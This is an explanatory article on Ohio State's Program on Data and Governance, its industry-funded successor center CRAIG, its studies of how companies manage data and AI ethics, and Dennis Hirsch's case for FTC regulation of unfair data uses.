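# Ohio State's Program on Data and Governance and its research on corporate AI ethics

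## The program, its purpose and its history

The Program on Data and Governance at Ohio State University, in Columbus, studies how companies and public bodies should govern their use of personal data and artificial intelligence (AI), including what the law should require of them and what they should do where the law sets no rules. The university's Moritz College of Law and its data science institute, the Translational Data Analytics Institute, run the program jointly. Dennis Hirsch, a professor of law and of computer science, was its director by 2017 and still held the post in October 2025. In those years, the program studied how companies manage the ethics of data and AI and analyzed an Ohio law that rewards good cybersecurity. Hirsch also argued that regulators should forbid unfair uses of data instead of relying on people's consent.

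### The CompuCredit case

A case from the 2000s illustrates the problem behind this work. CompuCredit, an Atlanta company, marketed Visa cards to people with poor credit ratings. It lowered some customers' credit limits based on a "behavioral" scoring model that counted certain purchases against them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in June 2008. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) lists payments that could reduce a customer's credit, including those to marriage counselors, personal counselors, pawnshops, massage parlors, bars and nightclubs, pool halls, tire repair shops and direct marketing merchants. It also lists cash advances, which CompuCredit's own mailings had promoted as a benefit of the card.

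*Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024), the book that came out of the program's study of companies, describes how CompuCredit's model worked. The company first gathered data on past customers who had defaulted. It then compared their card use with other customers' and found that they had paid pawnshops, massage parlors and marriage counselors far more often. Finally, it treated current customers who made such payments as likely to default and cut their credit limits. It could act on the correlation without showing that counseling leads to default. This is a simple example of advanced analytics, a family of techniques, including machine learning, that find patterns in large data sets and use them to predict things about people.

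The book describes the company cutting limits in half, which seems to conflate two practices. According to the FTC, CompuCredit withheld half of the advertised credit line from holders of one card until the fourth month, regardless of what they bought. The FTC gave no fixed size for the separate cuts based on the scoring model. Some of these lowered the limit below what the customer already owed, and CompuCredit then charged an over-limit fee.

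The FTC charged CompuCredit with deception over what the company left out of its mailings. The mailings offered credit of "up to" $3,250 and invited people to draw cash with the card, but for years they did not mention that doing so could shrink the credit line. In early 2005 CompuCredit added a reference to "behavior scoring" in the middle of a page of dense small print, which the FTC did not accept as adequate disclosure. Hirsch and colleagues point out that the charge rested on CompuCredit's misrepresentations about the model and not on its use of the model, which in itself broke no law.

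CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) put the credits to customers' accounts at more than $114 million. That figure covers the whole case, including large undisclosed fees on a different card, so it does not measure the harm done by the scoring. The terms the agency announced included a duty to disclose restrictions on available credit and a ban on misrepresentation, but none stopped the company from scoring people by where they shopped.

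That outcome fits the model of privacy law known as notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree or refuse. By that standard, CompuCredit's fault was inadequate notice. If it had prominently disclosed that a payment to a marriage counselor might lower a customer's credit limit, it would have met the FTC's objection and could have continued the practice.

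Hirsch and colleagues leave open whether the company should have continued the policy. Fewer defaults would let it issue more cards, at lower rates, to people who could not otherwise get one. A lower limit may also keep a customer who is heading for trouble from borrowing more. But the model penalized people for trying to save their marriages, and customers who knew this might avoid counseling, which would hurt their spouses and children as well as themselves. If people of one race or sex use their cards at these businesses more than others do, the policy could also have a disparate impact, the legal term for disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking rule does to a protected group without sufficient justification. General ethical principles don't help a manager much more, because a duty to do good equally supports widening access to credit and not discouraging counseling.

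Other companies have faced similar choices. In one of the book's examples, Hewlett-Packard scored each of its 300,000 employees on how likely they were to quit and gave the scores to selected managers. The scores could help the firm keep people it valued, but they could also turn a manager against someone who had no thought of leaving.

### What the program does

The Program on Data and Governance describes its mission as helping society "realize the full benefits of data while safeguarding against its harms". Its research compares ways of governing data, from law and ethics to technology and social norms, and has recently expanded to include national security and immigration. The program also hosts conferences and lectures, takes part in regional and national policy forums, and recruits affiliated faculty from outside the law school, in computer science, business, public affairs, philosophy,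 medicine and public health. The law college described the research as non-partisan in a job notice, *Sr. Research Associate* (Ohio State University, 2023), and said the program advises businesses as well as policymakers.

The Program on Data and Governance's web page gives no founding date. The earliest dated record is in the program's *2017 Highlights* (2021), a list of events that begins on January 6, 2017, when Hirsch was already called director. That October, the program published a white paper with the International Association of Privacy Professionals on the growing overlap between jobs in security, privacy and information governance. The people on the list worked on varied subjects. Efthimi Parasidis, a faculty affiliate, discussed a compensation fund for data breach victims, and Bryan Choi worked on the legal issues facing programmers of driverless cars.

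Hirsch moved into data law from environmental law. He earned his law degree at Yale, practiced with the firms Sidley Austin and Porter Wright Morris & Arthur, and began his teaching career in environmental law, on which he co-wrote a textbook now in its fourth edition. His Ohio State University faculty profile, *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D*, lists a 2006 article on what privacy regulation can learn from environmental law. In 2010 he went to the University of Amsterdam on a Fulbright professorship to research Dutch codes of conduct for data protection. In Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Guiding AI with values that protect us all*, he compares the privacy and fairness injuries of the information economy to the pollution of the smokestack economy. One lesson he draws from environmental law is that society does not put up with irresponsible behavior for long.

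In July 2018 he took part in a US Senate subcommittee's roundtable on consumer data. The Program on Data and Governance published its white paper on Ohio's Data Protection Act in March 2019, hired Christina Drummond as program manager in July and published the first findings of its company study in September, according to its *2019 Highlights* (2021). The study's final report followed in October 2020, with a month of webinars, according to the program's *2020 Highlights* (2021).

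In 2021, Hirsch, Brian Sampsel and Kirk Herath set up the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group, which formalized the program's already close dealings with the companies it studied. Nine companies and the university met every six weeks to compare how they managed data ethics (Ohio State University, 2022). The group took no positions on public policy. A later member list in the program's *Partnering with the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group* includes only three companies: the insurer Nationwide, the lender Bread Financial and the chipmaker Intel.

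### The Center on Responsible AI and Governance

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, awarded a grant for the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), a much larger venture of this kind. CRAIG joins Ohio State with Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers universities. The Translational Data Analytics Institute's *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI* (2025) announced the center on August 27, with Hirsch as leader. His three Ohio State partners are the business scholar Aravind Chandrasekaran and the computer scientists Srinivasan Parthasarathy and Rajiv Ramnath. Chandrasekaran and Parthasarathy had worked with him on the company study.

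CRAIG was created as a center of the law college in January 2026, with Ohio State as lead university and Hirsch as director, according to *CRAIG -- Moritz College of Law Center* (Smith and Barnett, 2026), an exchange between a vice provost and the law dean. The center funds research, trains students and holds online sessions every two months in which members share problems and practices, much as the working group did. Northeastern expects it to support 30 doctoral researchers over five years.

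It is less clear whether Hirsch still directs the older program. The latest dated statement that he does is in the Translational Data Analytics Institute's *Dennis Hirsch Invested as Lawrence “Larry” Herman Professor in Law* (2025), dated October 8, 2025, after CRAIG's announcement. An undated profile at the university's ethics center still gave him the title in May 2026. His Ohio State faculty profile, also undated, lists him as director of CRAIG and doesn't mention the program. The program's own page, which was online in March 2026, lists no director.

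None of this means that the program has closed. It seems to share an office, or at least a budget line, with CRAIG. Ohio State University's 2026 job advertisement, *Assistant Director, The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)*, lists the position in a department called "Law | Data and Governance". The duties include CRAIG's annual Distinguished Lecture, and the program has long run a yearly event of the same name. Hirsch directs CRAIG and is the last person known to have directed the program.

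### Who pays and who chooses

CRAIG follows a standard NSF model, the Industry-University Cooperative Research Center (IUCRC). The NSF pays for administration, and the universities supply faculty, students and facilities. The members, which can be companies or government agencies, pay for the research. According to the Ohio State Alumni Magazine, the NSF's contribution is $1.47 million. Rutgers has an NSF award for $510,816, titled *IUCRC Phase I*, and it is unclear whether the $1.47 million includes it.

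Ohio State University's Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) lists eleven companies as current members: American Family Insurance, Cardinal Health, Cisco, Ford, Fortive, Honda, Merck, Meta, Nationwide, NetJets and Worthington Steel. Bread Financial, an early member, is no longer among them. Large companies pay $50,000 and get two votes on the Industry Advisory Board, while smaller ones pay $25,000 and get one. Members also get early access to any intellectual property from the research and a royalty-free license to use it.

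The votes matter because the board decides which projects the Center on Responsible AI and Governance funds. Each year, academics and members meet to identify gaps in knowledge, the academics propose projects to fill them, the board chooses and funds projects, and the academics carry them out. In the first round, the call for proposals went out on April 1, 2026. The members and the center's academic leaders planned to choose eight to ten finalists, who would pitch to the board in early June, and the board's decision was due on June 15. Most awards were to run for a year and pay $50,000 to $75,000.

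CRAIG offers researchers funding and a chance to learn from companies, which know how they use AI and where their controls fail but seldom tell outsiders. Academics have few other ways to find out, for example, whether a method of auditing AI works inside an insurer. Each CRAIG project has an industry adviser who is supposed to help it get data and put its findings to use. Hirsch argues that industry's involvement makes the research more effective because companies will implement the results.

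The risk is that firms will choose research topics when they have a stake in the results. CRAIG's criteria for judging proposals include "responsiveness to industry needs", and it lists a better reputation among the benefits for companies that join. The Ohio State group has received industry money before. Facebook, now Meta, made a gift toward the company study, and Nationwide supported the program's lecture. But a donor to a study that scholars have designed has less influence over the research than a board that votes on what scholars will study.

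CRAIG states some safeguards. Academics carry out the research "to scholarly standards", and projects must be pre-competitive, meaning that they interest the members in common and are not product development for one of them. The voting rules keep any single company from dominating the board. Cansu Canca, who directs responsible AI practice at Northeastern, goes further in Northeastern University's *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center*, saying the arrangement allows academic rigor "without raising any doubt that industry influences our research or our objectivity". That may well be true of how researchers reach their findings, but it cannot be true of the choice of subject, because the members help to name the problems and then vote on the proposals.

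Ohio State University lists four projects for 2026–27, all led by its own researchers. Three come from computer science and deal with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. One audits the data that agents reach, another automatically probes agents for security flaws, and the third enforces the order of priority among their instructions and records their decisions. The fourth project, from the business school, studies whether lean management tools can help companies extend responsible AI practices. The call for proposals had also invited work on gaps in AI regulation, liability for injuries that AI causes, and the health and skills of workers, but none of the four projects covers these subjects. A single round with four winners is too little evidence to show a bias, and a shortage of good proposals in law would have produced the same list. Still, a company has more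 to fear from research on its liability than from a better security test. The center can also do research that the board did not choose, since the assistant director's duties include running projects outside the NSF model.

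## How companies manage data ethics: the 2017 to 2020 study

The program studied how companies handle choices like CompuCredit's, where a use of data is legal but may still hurt people. Hirsch led a team from law, sociology, business, computer science and philosophy. They asked managers why their companies set limits that the law did not require, and how they decided where to set them. The managers called this work data ethics management, and most companies now call it responsible AI management.

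The team published its results three times. *Corporate Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2019) gave first observations from the interviews while the survey was still under way. The full report, *Business Data Ethics*, covered both the interviews and the survey. The Center for Ethics and Human Values announced it on September 27, 2020 (*Data ethics team including CEHV Director Piers Turner releases major report*, 2020), just before the program's month of webinars, and a 2021 version has the subtitle *Emerging Trends in the Governance of Advanced Analytics and AI*. The open-access book that Springer published in 2024 uses the same interviews and survey and adds some later developments in law. The three publications therefore draw on one body of evidence, which the team had finished collecting by January 2020, well before ChatGPT.

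### Who took part

Hirsch and colleagues interviewed 23 people between September 2017 and March 2019. They began with their own contacts and asked each person to suggest others. Fourteen worked for companies, in fields such as telecommunications, social media, pharmaceuticals and insurance. The other nine worked for law firms, consultancies and think tanks that advise companies. The interviews lasted 75 minutes on average.

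The survey ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Five industry groups sent it to 246 member companies: the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Information Accountability Foundation and the Software and Information Industry Association. Fifty-one companies responded, but only 24 completed the whole questionnaire. The published results come from a core sample of 31 that had at least answered the question about their policies on risk. Thirteen of these were information technology companies. Several questions received only 27 to 29 answers, so one company's answer can change a percentage by more than three points.

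Besides Facebook's gift, the study received money from the program itself and the Risk Institute at Ohio State's business school. Hirsch and colleagues still use Facebook as an example of what can go wrong, citing the Cambridge Analytica affair several times. In that affair, a political consultancy used the data of 87 million Facebook users to infer their personalities and aim political ads at them.

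### The risks managers saw

Survey respondents rated how much attention companies gave to each of seven risks. Eighty percent reported a great deal of attention to privacy. Nearly half said the same of discrimination, unfairness and opaque algorithms, and slightly fewer said it of errors. Manipulation ranked lower, although more than 60% thought it relevant and the Cambridge Analytica affair was recent. Most considered the displacement of workers by automation essentially irrelevant. One interviewee strongly disagreed, warning that driverless cars could put huge numbers of people out of work and saying that people in the industry didn't think they had to care.

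This ranking may partly reflect who answered the survey. Privacy officers and lawyers ran data ethics at most of these companies, and the groups that distributed the survey work on privacy and data policy. People in those jobs are likely to notice a privacy problem before a labor problem.

One interviewee described a maker of smart toothbrushes that was under economic pressure to sell its customers' brushing data to insurers, who could infer a risk of heart disease from it. Another asked what a company should do if women's online behavior shows less interest in certain highly paid jobs. It could show the job ads equally to men and women, or target them using the data and reinforce the existing pattern. The company's data scientists said they could build the system either way but wanted someone to tell them when a prediction counted as discrimination.

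A clear majority of survey respondents said the law either failed to address the harms of advanced analytics or addressed them ambiguously. Consent didn't resolve the ethical questions either, because a company often collects data before it knows what it will look for.

### Why companies go beyond the law

Hirsch and colleagues used grounded theory, going back and forth between what people told them and existing ideas to see which fit best, rather than starting with a theory to test. They chose research on "beyond compliance" behavior, where a company does more than the law requires, and on the social license to operate. A social license is the public acceptance a company needs to carry on its business, apart from any legal permit. A factory with all its permits can still lose customers or provoke stricter laws if the public turns against it. Scholars had mostly applied the idea to pollution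 and to working conditions in supply chains. Hirsch and colleagues argue that a company's acceptance now also depends on how it uses data.

The managers gave six kinds of reason for the effort, most of them strategic. One was reputation, above all with customers but also with regulators and business partners. Another was future regulation, which some companies hoped to prevent, some to influence, and others to be ready for. Companies also wanted to keep their data scientists, who were in short supply and could leave an employer whose projects offended them. Some managers expected a competitive advantage from products that customers trusted, and several said their companies acted from sincere values, often those of a chief executive.

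The remaining, less obvious reason is that a process for settling ethical questions would let some companies use more of their data. A consultant described companies that could not agree on which uses were acceptable and so did nothing, getting perhaps 30% or 40% of the data's value. He called this "reticence risk". A company with this motive does not adopt data ethics mainly to restrain itself, though better decisions may still protect people.

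The survey offers some support for the idea that outside pressure leads companies to adopt policies for managing the risks of big data. More than 75% of companies in industries that had faced critical media coverage had such a policy, compared with 40% of companies in other industries. Pressure from advocacy groups, employees and investors was also associated with having a policy. None of these differences is statistically significant, and in such a small sample they could easily be due to chance. About half of the respondents dated the media pressure on their industry to 2015–2019, and almost three-quarters of those companies adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019. Because these periods overlap, the timing doesn't show whether the pressure led to the policies.

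If reputation is the main motive, it should influence companies most where outsiders can see what they do. Companies that sold mainly to consumers were more likely to have a policy than those that sold mainly to other businesses, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.21, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five). Hirsch and colleagues note that most of these ethical choices never become public. A company that quietly scores people and is unlikely to be found out has much less reason to fear losing its social license.

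### Deciding by feel

A company that decides to do more than the law requires needs a way to tell acceptable projects from unacceptable ones. Piers Turner, the philosopher on the team, said in the Center for Ethics and Human Values' *Director Piers Turner co-author of new article on corporate data ethics* that companies "struggle to figure out what they are supposed to do".

One review had counted 84 sets of written principles for AI by 2019, and many survey respondents had seen some. The team expected companies to use them, but only three of the 14 company interviewees mentioned formal principles when they explained how decisions were made. The other 11 relied heavily on informal tests. A privacy professional at a technology company applied an "ear test", asking whether a proposal sounded right. Others asked whether their mother would think it was okay, how a grandmother would expect the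 company to use her data, how it would look in a newspaper, or whether it was "creepy".

Hirsch and colleagues find two ideas behind these tests: staying within what people expect, and treating others as you would want to be treated. They say managers prefer the tests partly because broad principles can support opposite conclusions, as in the CompuCredit case. One manager also feared "analysis paralysis" if every project became a philosophical debate. Another reason is that few of the people involved had studied ethics. Of 22 survey respondents who described their training, twelve had a law degree and one had a degree in ethics. The tests also suit companies that want to avoid a public backlash, because those companies need to guess what would upset the public.

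A gut feeling is hard to teach, and two managers may not share it. It also depends on the manager's experience. Someone who has never been refused credit may not foresee how cutting a credit limit affects a person with few other ways to borrow.

Formal principles did not solve the problem for the companies that had them. A Silicon Valley company tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions and gave up when they reached 34 pages. The person who described that attempt also supplied the "creepy" test, so the division between the eleven companies with informal approaches and the three with formal principles is less clear than it looks. A health care manager who was drafting a code of ethics also turned its principles into questions for data scientists, including "Do you feel right about what you're doing?"

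Flat prohibitions worked better. Some companies would not sell data to the government, and others would not sell their marketing data to anyone who might use it for another purpose. These rules are easy to follow, but they cover only the cases someone has anticipated.

### The missing middle layer

Hirsch and colleagues see room for company policy between broad principles and gut feeling, and call this policy the "missing middle layer". A company can build it from its own decisions, much as judges build case law. At a pharmaceutical company, an employee with a new project first consulted the existing rules. If these were unclear, the employee asked a trained colleague, whose answer became part of the rules for later projects. A health care company used its past decisions similarly, and reviews went faster when a project resembled one it had already considered.

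By contrast, the Silicon Valley company with the 34 pages of questions didn't reliably record the details of its decisions, and its staff changed so often that someone with less than ten years there counted as a veteran. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that older, heavily regulated industries already had procedures for recording decisions and could adapt them to data ethics. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing two companies from such industries with one Silicon Valley company.

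Precedents speed up decisions, and when they are written down, others can examine and correct them. They can also spread a mistake if the first decision was bad. The study has no evidence on how often companies later changed a rule.

### Who spots a problem and who decides

Most companies gave data ethics to people who already had another job. Of the 28 that said who had primary responsibility, nine named a privacy officer, nine a legal or compliance manager and four a data ethics officer. Three said no one in particular was responsible. Five of 29 companies (17.2%) had a chief data ethics officer, while 26 of 29 (89.7%) had a chief privacy officer. The data ethics post was newer and was meant to be broader, covering bias, manipulation and other harms that can arise even when no one's identity is revealed. One chief executive told the new officer to drop "compliance" from her title because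 the job was about customer trust.

Whoever is responsible still has to find out about risky projects. At some fast-moving technology companies, a central team visited the business units, met developers and settled problems on the spot. This was quick, but one team had 12 people for 2,000 deployments around the world, and a member worried constantly about what the team was missing.

In the more common arrangement, a "hub and spokes", a junior privacy or ethics specialist in each business unit reviewed projects, approved the simple ones and sent the hard ones to the center. An interviewee compared it to an emergency room, where a nurse treats cuts and scrapes but a doctor sets broken bones. The system depended on junior specialists recognizing serious cases, so some companies were developing checklists to prompt them.

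A few companies also sought advice from outsiders. Before letting users share all their searches on Facebook, a search engine company consulted an outside panel, which unanimously advised against even a voluntary option because people would not foresee the consequences. Only three of 27 companies had an external advisory committee.

Technical tools helped with narrower problems. Many large technology companies used differential privacy, a mathematical method that lets analysts study a group while limiting what they can learn about any one person in it. But the method doesn't address whether a company should do a project in the first place. One interviewee pointed out that a company could still use it in a project to work out which data points reveal that someone is gay.

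Companies sent their hardest cases either to a single senior official or to a data ethics committee drawn from several departments. An official with access to the chief executive can decide quickly. A committee is slower, but it includes people from law, engineering, security and communications, who may each notice a different problem. Most of the companies interviewed used a committee. In the survey, which covered how companies identified ethical risks, nine of 27 (33.3%) had formal review by a committee or similar body, while eleven had only an informal review or no process.

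Hirsch and colleagues expect committees to make better decisions, and they expect the difference in speed to shrink as staff in the business units learn to apply committee precedents. This is reasonable, but they did not compare the quality of decisions. A committee's powers also matter. Some committees could cancel a project, and Microsoft's ethics committee reportedly vetoed major sales, but others could only make recommendations. One committee worked by consensus and kept adjusting a project until everyone accepted it. According to a member, everyone always did. The adjustments may have been valuable, but a committee that always reaches agreement may seldom have to tell a business unit to stop.

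### What the study could not show

The participants in this study were unusually interested in data ethics. The interviewees came through recommendations, and the surveyed companies belonged to groups concerned with data policy and chose to reply. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that the results probably look better than a random sample's would. The unflattering findings are therefore the most persuasive. If even these companies mostly decided by feel, less interested ones are unlikely to have had better methods.

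Nearly all the evidence also comes from managers and their advisers describing their own work. The team points out, in discussing competitive advantage, that a data ethics manager has an incentive to believe that data ethics helps the company. The study did not measure harm, so it can show that a company had a committee, but not that fewer customers lost credit or suffered discrimination as a result. Hirsch and colleagues say their findings describe current practice, not best practice, and they call for research on which methods work.

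Because the team talked to senior people, it also could not see what engineers did each day. The legal scholar Ari Waldman had studied that daily work for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). He interviewed technologists and lawyers and found that privacy was a narrow concern that barely figured in design, whatever chief privacy officers intended. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he argued that technology companies shape how their employees think about privacy, so that even those who care about it end up helping the companies collect data.

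Waldman studied privacy, not all of data ethics, so his work doesn't refute the Ohio State findings, but it offers another way to read them. The managers in the Ohio State study often presented ethics to colleagues as product improvement, because engineers took offense at an "ethics review". Hirsch and colleagues treat this as a sensible way to get cooperation. On Waldman's account, it could also be how a company turns an ethical objection into a question about product design. Interviews with managers alone cannot show which reading is right.

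### The 2023 survey and newer evidence

The program returned to the subject in 2023 with a survey funded by Cisco. *Responsible AI Management* (Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz) reports 75 usable responses, mostly from large US companies. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) alone had emailed the survey to 35,000 people, so the response rate was very low. Hirsch said that a broader look at American businesses would give a less optimistic picture (Grabmeier, 2024, *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*).

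Sixty-eight percent of respondents called responsible AI management important or extremely important to their company, but only 29% said the company had implemented it to a large or very large extent. Fifty-three percent had internal policies for their data scientists, but 63% described their way of making ethical judgments as ad hoc. Only 19% considered responsible AI when evaluating employees, and only 25% measured their company's performance on it. A company that doesn't measure its performance will find it hard to know whether its program is doing any good.

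The main finding was that responsible AI management benefits companies. Every respondent who answered the question reported at least a little value, and almost 40% reported "a lot" or "a great deal". Product quality ranked highest among six kinds of value, ahead of trust and legal risk. Hirsch attributes this to clear rules letting employees innovate with more confidence, which fits what the earlier interviewees had said about reticence risk.

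However, these ratings are weak evidence of actual value. Hirsch and colleagues did not compare the benefits with the costs, and they accepted only respondents who felt able to put a value on their company's efforts. Even people who described their company's program as nonexistent reported some value from it. The team also linked particular activities to particular benefits, such as internal policies to greater trust, but described these links as preliminary. Fourteen activities and six kinds of value make 84 possible pairs, and about eight would pass by chance at the 90% confidence level used. The team also required the differences to be large, but chance differences are often large in a small sample.

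The 2024 book predicted that data ethics committees would spread. In the 2023 survey, 56% of companies had an internal committee, compared with 33% that had formal committee review in 2019–20. The increase fits the prediction but does not confirm it. The earlier survey asked how companies identified risks, the later one asked whether they had set up a committee, and the samples were different. Both sets of figures also come from the team that made the prediction. A proper test would need an independent survey that asked comparable companies the same question over several years. Large samples are feasible, since Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed 1,000 organizations in 20 industries about their safeguards and governance for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024).

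Surveys from 2025 agree with the program's survey on business value. According to PwC (2025), nearly 60% of executives said responsible AI improved efficiency and return on investment. In EY's survey of large corporations, 81% of respondents reported better innovation and 54% reported revenue growth, according to Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025). Both firms sell advice on responsible AI, and both results again rely on what executives say about their own companies. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to adopt responsible AI practices and to grow. Nearly all the organizations in EY's survey also reported financial losses from AI-related problems, including compliance failures and biased outputs.

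## Hirsch's case for regulating unfair uses of data

In his legal writing, Hirsch argues that public authorities should set some limits for every company, rather than leaving companies to choose all their own limits, as those in the study did. In *That's Unfair! Or is it?*, Hirsch (2015) proposed that the FTC set such limits through its unfairness authority, which lets it stop practices that unfairly injure consumers even when no one was deceived. He was then teaching at Capital University, also in Columbus. In *From Individual Control to Social Protection*, Hirsch (2020) argued more broadly that privacy law should no longer depend on individuals controlling their own data.

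### Why consent fails

Hirsch starts from the fact that companies can infer latent data, such as a pregnancy or a mental illness, from the surface data people hand over, such as a list of purchases. His usual example is the retailer Target. It compared its sales records with birth listings and baby-shower registries and found about two dozen products that women often bought in the months before giving birth, including unscented lotion, calcium supplements and hand sanitizer. It then gave current customers a pregnancy score and mailed baby coupons to those who scored high. A father complained to a store about the coupons his fifteen-year-old daughter was getting, and later apologized because she turned out to be pregnant.

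A shopper who lets a store record her purchases has agreed to reveal that she bought lotion. She can't tell what else the purchase reveals, because the store infers it from patterns in other women's purchases. A longer privacy notice would not help her much. In *Data Ethics*, an article for risk managers, Hirsch (2019) concludes that people in her position cannot make a meaningful choice about sharing surface data, such as her lotion purchase.

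Some of the harms also have little to do with privacy. Amazon built a tool to sort résumés and trained it on those of its current employees, most of whom were men. The tool learned to reject résumés that mentioned a women's college or a women's sports team, and Amazon abandoned it before using it. Applicants want an employer to read their résumés, so asking for their consent would not have protected them.

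Hirsch concludes in *From Individual Control to Social Protection* that public authorities must decide which uses of predictive analytics are acceptable. This conclusion depends on both the failure of consent and the premise that companies won't restrain themselves enough. The failure of consent isn't enough by itself, because in *Data Ethics* he uses it to urge companies to do more than the law requires, which would leave the decision with them. The program's own study gives some support for the premise about companies, since most of the choices it covered never became public.

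Solove and Hartzog (2024) find that most privacy laws still follow the older approach, which they call the "Individual Control Model", even though states have been passing new laws rapidly.

### What he takes from environmental law

Pollution is the textbook case of a harm that a business imposes on people who never agreed to it. Residents aren't expected to negotiate one by one with a factory over its smoke. The government decides how much is acceptable, taking into account the value of what the factory makes. Hirsch has applied this thinking to data since 2006. Ohio State University's list of his publications includes a 2014 article that treats big data as "the new oil", a valuable fuel that also pollutes. The comparison suits prediction well because other shoppers' data made it possible to infer the girl's pregnancy, and she had no say over what they shared.

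He also wrote about Project XL, a program in which the US Environmental Protection Agency let companies depart from its standard rules if they achieved better results. His proposal for data has some of the same flexibility, because it relies on a general standard that the FTC would apply case by case.

The analogy is weaker for measurement. A regulator can measure the sulfur dioxide leaving a chimney and set a numerical limit, but it can't measure unfairness that way. Hirsch therefore needs a legal standard in place of a numerical limit, and he finds one in the FTC Act.

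### The unfairness test

Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

In the 1970s the FTC used its unfairness power aggressively, and critics accused the commissioners of enforcing their personal views. At one point Congress withheld funding and the agency shut down for several days. The FTC narrowed its unfairness policy in 1980, and Congress wrote the narrower version into law in 1994.

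Hirsch thinks predictive analytics fits the test well. An injury is substantial if it is more than trivial or speculative, and losing access to a job, a loan, insurance or housing clearly qualifies. Consumers cannot avoid the injury because few know what companies collect and fewer still understand what companies infer from it. Here Hirsch reuses his argument about consent to support an element of a legal claim. The last condition requires the FTC to weigh harms against benefits, which Hirsch considers the right way to separate good uses of data from bad ones.

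Hirsch concludes that both privacy harms and discriminatory harms are substantial, but his reasoning covers only lost opportunities. As he notes, lawyers disagree about whether purely emotional harm counts as substantial injury. The Target customer lost no job or loan when her father found out she was pregnant, so the best-known example of the problem might fail the first condition.

Hirsch wants the FTC to rely on "established public policies" so that the weighing isn't subjective. His list includes constitutional rights to privacy and equal protection, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main civil rights statutes, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops employers and health insurers from acting on genetic risks. Under the statute, the FTC "may consider" such policies as evidence but may not make them the primary basis for a decision, so Hirsch overstates their role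 when he says that Congress instructed the FTC to ground its decisions in them.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Hirsch compares similar cases to find the difficult ones. If Target refused job interviews to women with high pregnancy scores, it would be discriminating by sex and probably breaking the law. If a lender used an algorithm to turn away people likely to have a heart attack, and the algorithm happened to single out a racial group, the result might be disparate impact. But if the algorithm affected all races and other protected groups equally, ordinary discrimination law would not help the people turned away, because being at risk of a heart attack does not count as a disability under federal law.

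The lender denies credit to people who may never fall ill and who may be working hard to stay healthy, but it may also lose less money and charge everyone else lower interest. Hirsch says the FTC should weigh these effects but does not say what it should decide. He adds that more research is needed to turn the established policies into a usable framework. A company with this algorithm could not tell from his article whether it was allowed to use it.

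### The test applied to CompuCredit

Hirsch mentions CompuCredit's scoring model in the 2015 article but never applies the three conditions to it, so the following application is not his.

Injury is fairly easy to establish for customers whose limits fell below what they already owed, because CompuCredit charged them a fee. Those who lost only unused credit have a weaker claim, although Hirsch would count reduced access to credit as a substantial injury. Damage to marriages is harder to include. The rule could not deter customers from counseling until they knew about it, so this harm would mostly begin once the company disclosed it.

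Disclosure also affects the second condition, that customers could not avoid the injury. Nobody could avoid the rule while it was hidden. If CompuCredit had announced it prominently, the company could have argued that customers could avoid the injury by paying the counselor in cash. The FTC might reply that people with poor credit have few other ways to pay, or that a lender should not make them hide their counseling. Disclosure would be a much weaker defense for a modern model with thousands of inputs, which no customer could understand or work around.

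The benefits depend on how much including marriage counseling improved the model's predictions of default, which the FTC had no need to measure in a deception case. The counseling rule did little good if missed payments and cash advances already identified nearly all the risky customers, but it might have lowered the cost of credit for many people if it greatly improved the predictions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the statutes on Hirsch's list, weighs against the company because it forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, and most people who pay marriage counselors are married.

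On these facts the secret rule was probably unfair, unless it predicted default unusually well. A clearly disclosed rule could go either way.

### Objections

Hirsch uses the Wyndham case to answer the fair objection that businesses cannot tell in advance what the FTC will find unfair. Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times, and the FTC called its poor security unfair. Wyndham replied that the agency had no authority over data security and had issued no rules on it. In 2014 a federal district court rejected both arguments. It held that the three-part test gave companies enough notice and that the FTC could develop the details case by case. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015, after Hirsch's article appeared.

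Hirsch admits that this leaves companies uncertain but thinks it better than rigid rules in a field that changes quickly. But cases give good guidance only if the parties litigate them. Before Wyndham, every company that the FTC had accused of unfair data security settled. In 2018 another appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order requiring the laboratory LabMD to have a reasonable security program, because the order was too vague. It is also harder to decide whether a lender may consider the risk of a heart attack than whether a password policy is reasonable.

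A more serious legal objection is that Congress never made the FTC a discrimination regulator. It passed separate civil rights laws for employment, housing and credit, each with its own limits and defenses, and a broad reading of "unfair" could bypass those limits and defenses. When the FTC considered general rules on commercial data in 2022, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the FTC Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance* warned that the agency would probably exceed its authority and should wait for guidance from Congress. In 2023 a federal court in Texas held that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's unfairness power, which has nearly the same wording as the FTC's, did not cover discrimination.

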